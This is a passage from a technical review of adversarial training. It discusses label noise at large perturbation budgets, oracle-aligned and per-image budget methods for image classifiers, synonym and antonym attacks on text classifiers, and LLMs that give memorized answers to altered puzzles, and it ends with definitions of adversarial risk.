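*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats the conflict as a form of label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. It describes an image's true label as a set of probabilities. For example, a clear photograph of a frog might be a frog with probability 1, and an attacked version with probability 0.9. If an attack did this to every training image, about 10% of the labels copied from the original images would effectively be wrong, even though "frog" would still be the best single label for every attacked frog. Label noise can therefore begin at budgets too small to change any image's class.

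They proved a lower limit on this noise that increases with the budget while the budget is small. To look for its effects, they used a robust network to compute attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept the altered images fixed, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With attacks of 16/255, the new network's test error eventually rose as training continued, a sign that it was memorising its training data. Test error did not rise in this way when they used unaltered images or added random noise of 80/255.

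This shows that attacked images harm training in a way that much larger random noise does not. It is weaker evidence about human labels, because Dong and colleagues did not ask people to label the attacked images. Attacks also leave patterns specific to the network used to compute them, and the new network may have memorised these patterns.

Their remedy replaces the copied label with a blend of that label and the predictions of a network already trained adversarially. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 41.42% to 48.80%. Robust accuracy at the best point in training was 47.35% without the blend and 49.05% with it, so most of the gain came from preventing a decline late in training.

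### Why large budgets are hard to train at

A network can also fail to learn at a large budget because training gets stuck. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) tracked networks during training on CIFAR-10. At large budgets, the gradients were small at first, so the weights stayed close to their random starting values. Late in training, the gradients were too large for the weights to settle. In some cases, usually with small networks and large budgets, the trained classifier gave every image the same answer.

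For a linear classifier, a constant answer can be the best possible result. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 1, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight and answers according to the sign of the result. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower x only to 0.4, so a larger weight of the right sign always helps. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2 and reverse the answer. A weight of zero, which ignores the input, then has a better worst case than any weight of the right sign. Liu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier reaches this point at some budget. The proof does not apply to deep networks, for which a constant answer may mean only that training failed to find something better.

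One solution is to start with a small budget and increase it during training. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, this lowered the error on unaltered digits from 1.56% to 1.08%, and the error under the Square attack from 19.58% to 16.78%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one network's error on unaltered images fell from 28.25% to 23.56%, while its error under attack hardly changed. The final budget and the labels were the same in each comparison, so the improvement must have come from making training easier.

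### Starting from a robust network

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, asked whether robustness at large budgets is impossible to learn or just hard to reach from randomly initialised weights. On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training stopped making progress at budgets above about 0.35. Changing the network's design, the optimiser or the learning rate made little difference.

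Training succeeded when it started from a network that was already robust at a smaller budget (0.3 for MNIST or 8/255 for CIFAR-10), but not when it started from an ordinary trained network. The successful training needed only five more passes through the training data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under a 200-step attack.

| Training budget | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
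| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The network trained at 32/255 correctly classified only a third of unaltered images. Its 16% robust accuracy at that size is too small a gain to justify such low accuracy on unaltered images, even if all the attacked images still show their original class.

On MNIST, the same approach gave 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Shaeiri and colleagues present this as progress because they think robustness should extend to the largest possible changes. But changes of that size can turn most digits into other digits, so a network with 90% robust accuracy must make many invariance errors.

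They also trained a network at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and no classifier should beat guessing. It scored 80% under the attack used in training. Running the attack with a smaller step size and 1,000 steps reduced this to 30%, and another version of the attack reduced it to between 14% and 20%, so the network had only learned to resist one weak attack. The network trained at 0.4 withstood the same stronger attacks, so its robustness seems real, at least when measured against the original labels.

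Addepalli and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 approach at 16/255. Starting from a robust network raised PGD-AT's accuracy on unaltered images from 64.93% to 72.04%, but lowered its accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 from 26.73% to 23.01%. AWP improved on both measures, from 71.63% to 75.28% on unaltered images and from 15.92% to 22.61% under GAMA. The original labels did not change, so the training procedure explains a good deal of AWP's poor result at 16/255.

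Training at 16/255 still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *SORA* (2026) compares fast methods of adversarial training, which save time by using attacks that need less computation. N-FGSM had the highest robust accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, 29.23% under a ten-step attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 61.20%, down from 79.05% with training at 8/255. The paper's new method, which adapts the size of the attack's steps, reached 67.66% on unaltered images and 27.12% under attack. Another method, MultiGrad, kept 74.87% on unaltered images but had no robustness. All these scores count only the original label as correct.

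### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed a method that treats harmless and harmful changes differently. They divide the norm ball around an image x into two sets:

- the oracle-invariant set, where O(x′) = O(x)
- the oracle-sensitive set, where O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Ideally, a network would keep its answer throughout the first set and give the oracle's new answer in the second. This goal sets no requirement for images that have no label, although a designer could train a network to reject them.

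Asking people to label every attacked image during training would be far too slow. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) instead uses two kinds of attack, one meant to produce harmless changes and the other harmful ones. The basic loss is the same as in TRADES:

L = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x + δ) ‖ target)

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, f gives the network's class probabilities, and β sets the weight of the second term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. In TRADES, the target is f(x), the network's prediction for the unaltered image. OA-AT changes the attack and the target as training proceeds:

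1. For the first quarter of training, the budget is a quarter of its final value. With a final budget of 16/255, that is 4/255.
2. The budget then grows steadily. Until it reaches 12/255, the attack raises the cross-entropy as usual and the target is f(x). Addepalli and colleagues consider changes of this size imperceptible.
3. For the last quarter of training, the budget grows from 12/255 to 16/255, and the method alternates between the two kinds of attack.

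To produce a harmful change, the method first computes a large attack, δ̂, whose size is at least the final budget. It then clips the change to the current budget to get a smaller one, δ. Attacks on robust networks tend to draw features of other classes, so the larger attack should show where the smaller one is heading. The target combines the network's predictions for the original image and the image with the larger change:

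target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂)

The value of α falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the original image a 90% probability of being a frog and a 2% probability of being a deer, and gives the heavily attacked image probabilities of 20% and 70%, respectively. At α = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% for frog, and 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 70% = 15.6% for deer. This target trains the network to be less certain about the frog while still classifying it as a frog.

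This is true of most images. When α is at least 0.8, the target can favour the new class only if the original class leads it by less than 25 percentage points on the unaltered image. OA-AT therefore relaxes the demand for a constant answer but does not teach the network the stated ideal, which is to give the oracle's new answer.

To produce a harmless change, the attack maximises

CE(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

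LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how differently a neural network represents two images internally. Subtracting it steers the attack away from changes that make the image look different. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1. The target is again f(x), so the network learns to keep its prediction.

### Results and the contribution of each part

AWP was the strongest earlier method that Addepalli and colleagues tested. The table compares it with OA-AT on networks of two sizes. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes. The "gradient-free" column combines Square with RayS, an attack based on binary search.

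| Data and network | Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 | 19.23 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 | 22.05 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 | 23.11 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | OA-AT | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 | 26.57 |
| Imagenette, smaller | AWP | 82.73 | 57.40 | 42.52 | 28.86 |
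| Imagenette, smaller | OA-AT | 82.98 | 59.31 | 48.01 | 31.78 |

OA-AT improved robustness at both budgets with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and took about as long to train as AWP. The gain at 8/255 is notable because the older methods all lost robustness at that budget when trained at 16/255.

At a budget of 16/255, PGD-AT trained at that budget scored 26.73% under GAMA, higher than the smaller OA-AT network's 22.73%. Addepalli and colleagues leave this PGD-AT network out of their main comparison because its accuracy on unaltered images is so low. They compare only networks with about 80% accuracy on those images.

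They also removed parts of OA-AT to see what each contributed. These results are for the smaller network on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Unaltered | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, neither special treatment | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |
| Growing budget, neither special treatment | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Growing budget, combined target only | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
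| Growing budget, similarity term only | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

The growing budget alone recovered 5.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images, and the two special treatments together added 3.1. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from easier training, with no change in how the method handles labels. This split depends somewhat on the order in which the changes were added, because the special treatments might have helped more with a fixed budget, a combination the experiment did not include.

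Each special treatment also lowered the score at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the higher scores obtained without the similarity term to stronger training attacks. Another possibility is that a model trained with full OA-AT more often changes its prediction when an attack has changed the true class, which would be correct but would count as a failure. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

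### Stand-ins for human judgement

During training, OA-AT uses the network's own prediction in place of a human oracle's in the combined target, and the network's internal representation to measure how similar two images look. If the network is already too invariant, both substitutes will miss changes that a person would see. For example, if it represents a frog and a deer-like frog almost identically, it will still predict "frog" for the attacked image, and the similarity term will hardly penalise the attack. Training will then reinforce the error it was supposed to prevent.

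Dong and colleagues offer some support for using a robust network as a substitute for the oracle. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the network's predicted probabilities near most training images are close to the true ones. But their bound on the error grows with the budget, so the guarantee is weakest at the large budgets that OA-AT uses.

Addepalli and colleagues found that the similarity measure LPIPS separated harmful attacks from harmless ones well when it was based on a robust network, but not when it was based on an ordinary one. For this test, they counted attacks computed from a robust network as harmful and attacks computed from an ordinary network as harmless. The test therefore shows that LPIPS based on a robust network can separate attacks by the kind of network that produced them. People judging the individual images might divide them differently.

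They also argue mathematically that a high enough λ stops the attack from changing the image's true label. When λ is very large, the best attack hardly changes the network's representation of the image. But this guarantees an unchanged label only if every change of class also changes that representation, and in an excessively invariant network some changes of class don't. In practice, they chose λ = 1 by looking at examples.

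Addepalli and colleagues also assume that the Square and RayS attacks preserve the label at 16/255, so they mainly report accuracy under these two attacks at that budget. Neither attack follows the gradients that add features of another class, and the examples in the paper look like the originals. But both attacks search for changes that alter the network's answer, and nothing in the search prevents those changes from also altering the label a person would give. A labelling study could test the assumption, but Addepalli and colleagues relied on visual inspection.

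The smaller OA-AT network scored 29.56% under the gradient-free attacks and 22.05% under AutoAttack at 16/255, and this gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. On the images that make up the difference, AutoAttack may have changed the true class, or it may have found a change that preserves the class but that the weaker attacks missed.

The scores also do not show whether OA-AT reduces invariance errors. Robust accuracy is 22%, so such errors would be certain only if more than 78% of test images could change class at 16/255, and Addepalli and colleagues did not measure that share. They also do not report accuracy on images that people had relabelled, so whether the method achieves its main purpose remains untested.

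### Low-contrast images change class sooner

Addepalli and colleagues noticed that some images lose their original class at much smaller budgets than others, and suggested contrast as a reason. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, low-contrast images seemed to change class at fairly small budgets, while high-contrast images kept their class even at large budgets.

This is plausible because the same budget can remove a larger share of the contrast when an object is close in brightness to its background. For example, if an object is 30/255 brighter than its background, an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make it disappear by darkening it by 15/255 and brightening the background by 15/255. If the difference is 150/255, the same changes leave a difference of 120/255, and the object is still obvious.

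This led them to use a smaller budget for SVHN, where many house numbers are faint. They treat 4/255 instead of 8/255 as the limit for imperceptible changes there, and use 12/255 as the larger test budget.

They also divided the test images by contrast and found that OA-AT's advantage over AWP grew with contrast. They take this as evidence that OA-AT is better at resisting harmless changes in particular, since strong attacks on high-contrast images are less likely to change the class. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on example images, and contrast is only a rough guide because a small high-contrast object can be easier to replace than a large faint one. Testing large budgets only on high-contrast images would still remove some of the most doubtful cases, with little downside.

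### A separate budget for each image

If images differ in how much change they can withstand, training could give each one its own budget. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, base the budget on the margin, d(x), which is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify x. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training tries to enlarge the margins of images that the network gets right:

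minimise over θ: Σ max{0, d_max − d(x)} + β · Σ J(θ, x, y)

The first sum covers correctly classified images, and the second covers misclassified ones, which receive ordinary training. To estimate a margin, the method runs an attack of a fixed size and then searches along the same direction for the point where the predicted class changes. Lowering the loss at that point moves the boundary away from the image. Ding and colleagues report that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method gives higher robust accuracy, averaged over several attack sizes, than training with a fixed budget.

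A classifier that always agrees with the oracle has a margin no larger than ε*(x), the distance at which the oracle's label changes. MMA training keeps enlarging each margin until it reaches d_max, so if d_max is greater than ε*(x), the method trains the network to keep its answer after the class has changed. The individual budgets remove the need to choose one ε for training, but choosing d_max still requires deciding how large a perturbation can be before it changes the class.

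In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) try to avoid overlaps between classes. They describe a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird whose norm ball at 8/255 contains images of a deer. Those deer images are not in the training set, so the example is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far apart.

After a warm-up period with a fixed budget, their method adjusts each image's budget on every pass through the data. It first attacks the image at slightly more than its current budget. If the network still gives the right label, the method raises the budget. If not, it attacks again at the current budget and lowers the budget if the network mislabels the image again.

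On CIFAR-10, this raised a large network's accuracy on unaltered images from 86.85% to 91.34%, and its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 from 44.84% to 46.54%. But its accuracy against attacks computed on a separate copy of the network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 59.58% to 68.80%, while accuracy under the 1,000-step attack fell by about one point.

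Balaji and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, where their baseline used a fixed training budget of 16/255. The attacks were targeted at random classes, and so easier to resist than untargeted ones. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.80% | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
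| Individual budgets | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Training with individual budgets gave clearly better results against attacks of up to 8/255, which covers the usual budgets, and worse results from 12/255. The 13-point loss at 16/255 is harder to judge because some attacks of that size may have changed what people see in the image.

Balaji and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 budgets and found that images with small budgets were often ambiguous and visibly changed class at 16/255, while images with large budgets kept a clear class. This suggests that the budgets roughly follow human judgement, although the evidence again comes from the researchers' own inspection of examples.

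The adjustment rule can still set the wrong budget because it depends only on the network's behavior. It gives a small budget to an image that people find clear if the network has trouble classifying it. If the network is too invariant around an image, the rule gives that image a larger budget, even if people already see another class in the perturbed image, and training with the larger budget then encourages more invariance. Comparing these budgets with human estimates of ε*(x) for a sample of images would show how often these errors happen.

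Training with large budgets is still difficult even when each image has its own budget. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives some images larger budgets than others, so it starts training at half the usual budget to keep the network from getting stuck.

### Leaving the important pixels alone

A different way to avoid harmful changes is to restrict where the attacker can make them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* protects the pixels that matter most for recognising the object. During training, it multiplies each attack by a mask:

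δ′ = δ · (1 − M(x))

The mask M(x) is 1 for important pixel values and 0 for all others, so the attack changes only the unimportant ones. A person can draw the mask, or a robust network can generate it. The automatic method selects the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half the total size of the network's gradient.

In principle, this reduces the conflict over labels, because an attacker who cannot change the frog's pixels will struggle to make it look like a deer. However, the experiments used a training budget of only 8/255, where few such conflicts arise. The table compares the method with ordinary adversarial training. During testing, AutoAttack could change every pixel. CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

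| Data and network | Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | standard | 74.39% | 68.33% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | automatic masks | 82.34% | 77.69% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | standard | 83.85% | 80.07% | 45.52% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | automatic masks | 86.07% | 81.26% | 36.50% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | standard | 34.63% | 27.79% | 4.59% |
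| CUB, ResNet-50 | human masks | 52.28% | 42.65% | 5.04% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | automatic masks | 57.21% | 43.97% | 1.64% |

Masking improved accuracy on unaltered images every time, but its effect at 8/255 was mixed. The larger CIFAR-10 network lost nine points at that budget, probably because training never attacked the important pixels and so didn't teach the network to ignore harmless changes to the object itself.

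The choice of mask also affected the results on the bird photographs. People marked only the bird, while automatic masks sometimes included the surroundings, such as a feeder beside a hummingbird. A feeder may help a network guess the species, even though altering it leaves the species the same. Human masks gave lower accuracy on unaltered images than automatic masks, but better robustness at 8/255.

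In a study from the same work, 330 people judged whether bird photographs had been altered. They noticed more than 80% of attacks at 8/255 but very few of the smallest ones. The study measures when a change becomes visible, but it can't show when a change alters the label because the participants did not name the species.

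## The same failure in text classifiers and language models

Researchers testing text classifiers must also limit how far an attacker may change a sentence. They usually count the words that differ or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that similar ones have similar numbers. Both measures have the same main fault as pixel norms, because a change that is small by either measure can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a larger one can preserve it.

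### One word that changes the answer

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, where a classifier labels a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it, or neither. The first sentence is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts." The second is "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters." The language model BERT, trained for this task, labeled the second as following from the first with 99.3% confidence.

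| Change | Words changed | Does the second sentence still follow? | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "employers" to "employer" in the first sentence, "continued" to "incessant" in the second | 2 | yes, despite the poor grammar | does neither (94.7%) |
| "Employers" to "employee" in the second sentence | 1 | no | follows (99.5%) |

BERT was wrong both times. The edit that changed the correct answer was smaller than the one that didn't, so any limit on the number of changed words that allows the larger edit also allows the smaller one.

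Embeddings do not solve the problem. In GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often appear in similar contexts, since people use both to describe things like the weather. Negation is also hard to detect by word overlap, because adding "not" leaves every other word in place.

Replacing words with synonyms or antonyms controls meaning only roughly. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in a sentence about the human race. Changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out" reverses the description of the weather but keeps the advice to go out, so if the task is to decide whether the speaker recommends outdoor activities, the correct answer is still yes.

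### Training against synonym swaps

Chen and colleagues call sensitivity adversarial examples "fickle" and invariance adversarial examples "obstinate". They use lists of allowed substitutions in place of a norm ball. To find a fickle example, their attack replaces any number of words with close neighbours in GloVe until the model's answer changes. To find an obstinate example, it replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and looks for cases where the answer stays the same.

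They tested BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on natural language inference and on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They left out sentence pairs whose label probably wouldn't change if a word were replaced with its antonym, such as pairs of questions that already differ in meaning.

The table compares four kinds of training. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training for text. SAFER is a certified method that randomly replaces words with their neighbours throughout training. The last column shows the better of two versions of Chen and colleagues' method. Each cell gives the success rates of the synonym attack and the antonym attack, in that order, and lower is better for both.

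| Task and network | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 36.6% / 57.5% | 21.7% / 56.5% | 10.6% / 63.3% | 25.7% / 34.3% |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 30.9% / 55.9% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 27.5% / 33.0% |
| Questions, BERT | 21.2% / 44.9% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 15.7% / 16.2% |
| Questions, RoBERTa | 18.9% / 40.5% | 13.0% / 42.4% | 4.9% / 46.1% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

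SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by at least two-thirds but raised that of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points. Accuracy on unaltered text would not have revealed the increase, because it stayed within 1.6 points of the ordinary network's in every case. Training SAFER with smaller batches of examples strengthened both effects.

The trade-off is less general than the SAFER column suggests. A2T also reduced synonym errors, but it left the antonym rate almost unchanged in three of four cases and lowered it by nearly nine points in the other. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER made the attack more successful on the Quora questions but had no significant effect on inference.

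For images, the conflict is unavoidable once a norm ball contains an image from another class. In text, the synonym and antonym lists are mostly separate, so a classifier could in principle keep its answer for synonym swaps and change it for antonym swaps. SAFER's extra errors therefore probably arise because training on many word swaps that leave the label unchanged makes the network insensitive to some swaps that matter. The neighbour lists may add to the problem if they include words with different or opposite meanings, because training then attaches the old label to a sentence it no longer fits.

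### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

Balanced Adversarial Training adds a term to the ordinary loss that acts on the network's internal representation of each text. Let x be the original text, xₛ a version with synonyms and xₐ a version with an antonym, and let d be the distance between two representations, which runs from 0 to 1. The better version of the method uses

loss = ordinary loss + λ · max{0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)}

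where λ sets the weight of the new term and m is a margin. Chen and colleagues got the best results with m close to 1. Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is 0.1 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 away. The term is then 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. It reaches zero only when the synonym version has the same representation as the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible. Ovalle and colleagues had used a related loss on digits, but theirs pulled invariance examples towards the original image.

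In all four cases, balanced training made both attacks less successful than against an ordinary network, so a model can become robust to one without becoming more vulnerable to the other. But balanced training also lost more than half of SAFER's improvement against synonyms, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trade-off remains.

The improvement against antonyms is harder to interpret because no one labelled the altered sentences. The training and the test used the same kind of substitution, so a network could do well by reacting to any antonym. The attack would count that reaction as correct even when the antonym leaves the correct answer the same.

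### Edits made by people

Having people make the edits avoids this uncertainty, because they can check that the right answer has changed. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed testing models on contrast sets, groups of similar examples that people make by changing a test example in small but meaningful ways. Counterfactually augmented data applies the same idea to training. People revise a text as little as possible until a different label fits, and the model trains on both versions.

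Automated attacks had also exposed the problem before 2022. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues used the term "undersensitivity" for reading comprehension models that fail to respond to meaningful changes. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack by Welbl and colleagues replaced names and other words with others of the same type. Earlier work on dialogue models used antonyms and negations. Another attack deleted words until the text was nonsense to people, yet the model still gave its original answer with high confidence. Such a text, like an unreadable image, no longer has a correct label.

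### Familiar problems with a decisive change

Large language models can make a similar mistake on problems that are common on the internet. Researchers test for this by changing a detail of a well-known problem so that the right answer changes, then comparing a model's scores on the two versions.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, altered 158 simple word problems in Chinese. One problem originally asked when two cars driving towards each other would meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so the correct answer is that they never meet.

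*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes 97 famous puzzles to make them trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each can meet a yellow one, and all end up maroon.

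Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) studied the newest models in *The Riddle Riddle*, using 30 riddles with the trick removed. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

| Study | Model | Original version | Altered version |
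|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Malek and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Malek and colleagues | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

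o1-mini's score fell partly because the altered competition problems are harder. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's to memorization. One problem originally required all the solutions to an equation, and the altered version required only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the altered version, o1-mini listed every solution it found. But for most models, fewer than 10% of errors on the harder problems exactly matched the old answer, so most of the errors are not invariance examples in the strict sense.

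The altered puzzles and riddles are easier than the originals, so difficulty cannot explain the models' results on them. Fascendini and colleagues tested 100 people, who scored 80.5% on the altered riddles and 50.5% on the originals. The nine models averaged 50.7% on the altered riddles and 84.9% on the originals, and about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick.

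Perhaps the models treat the change as a typing error and answer the question the user seems to have meant. That would be a deliberate and often helpful kind of robustness to small edits. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that the problems contained no errors and should be followed literally. The score of o1 on altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 22.7% to 26.3%, so typo correction explains at most some of the failures. The instruction also hurt some models. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems but lost 37 on the originals, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording.

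*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) is the closest parallel to the synonym and antonym tests. It changed one logical operator at a time, for example by removing a "not" or turning an "or" into an "and", and used a solver to compute the new answer. The same kind of edit could therefore change the answer or preserve it. On one set of logic problems, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B rose by 3.6 points after edits that preserved the answer and fell by 23.3 after edits that changed it. The model gave the old answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the problems have three possible answers and random guessing would produce the old one a third of the time. The difference in accuracy is more informative, although the study covered only small open models.

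### Memorization as a likely cause

These studies did not compare language models with and without robust training, so they do not show that robust training causes the failures. Memorization may be the cause. A model that has memorized a puzzle and its answer can repeat that answer when a detail of the puzzle changes, even if no one trained the model to ignore small edits.

Two experiments support this explanation. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their trivial puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. For example, chameleons became football fans. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66% and o3's from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore solve some of these problems when the wording did not resemble a famous puzzle. They still missed many of the rewritten puzzles, so memorization is not the only cause.

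Fascendini and colleagues measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorization does not make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude only 35%.

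A third result is consistent with memorization but has other possible explanations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, rewrote mathematics problems so that the original answer was given and one of the original numbers was the unknown. Related models tended to fail on the same rewritten problems, which could reflect shared training data or shared training methods.

More reasoning before answering may help, but the evidence is mixed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompting models to think in a structured way reliably improved scores but did not close the gap. Yan and colleagues saw little benefit from long reasoning on their altered problems. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that replaced an unusual condition with a more familiar one. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine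 models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the low scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may understate what those models can do. Newer models have since appeared.

A model might make this kind of error without having memorized a whole problem. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes 100 new medical questions that pair a familiar cue with a detail that rules out the usual answer. In one, a patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that raise the risk of a brain bleed, but has no brain. A model that has learned to associate these drugs with brain bleeds could get this question wrong.

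Training can also produce the failure directly. Model editing adjusts a language model's weights to change a fact it has learned. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), an edit made a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". The edited model also gave "English" when the sentence ended in "is not". The edit used only the positive sentence, so it did not penalise the model for ignoring "not".

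## Definitions of robustness that do not rest on one fixed radius

A classifier is stable around an input if its answer stays the same for every allowed change to that input. It is correct around the input if its answer for each altered version matches that version's true label. An edited language model that answers "English" with or without the word "not" is stable but wrong. Robust accuracy measures whether a classifier gives the right label for the original input and keeps it under every allowed change, so it measures correctness only when no allowed change alters the true label.

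Researchers have proposed several definitions of robustness that still make sense when a perturbation can change an input's true label. Some change which label the model's answer is compared with. Others replace the fixed-radius ball with a region adapted to each input, or let the classifier decline to answer.

### Stability and correctness

According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, which is broadly the share of inputs on which an attacker can make a model fail. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions by what they compare the model's answer with. Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered version within the budget, f is the model and O is the oracle:

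| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ O(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) |

The risk is the share of inputs x for which at least one x′ in the ball meets the definition's condition. The prediction-change definition measures only stability, the corrupted-instance definition is the usual robust error, and the error-region definition measures correctness. All three give the same result if the model is right about x and every x′ in the ball has the same true label as x. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk, but under the other two its risk can be high.

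Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, kept the comparison with the original label but restricted the attacker to changes that preserve it:

adversarial risk = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with O(x + δ) = O(x) of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ O(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ O(x)} ]

The subtraction removes mistakes that the model already makes on unaltered inputs, which count as ordinary errors instead.

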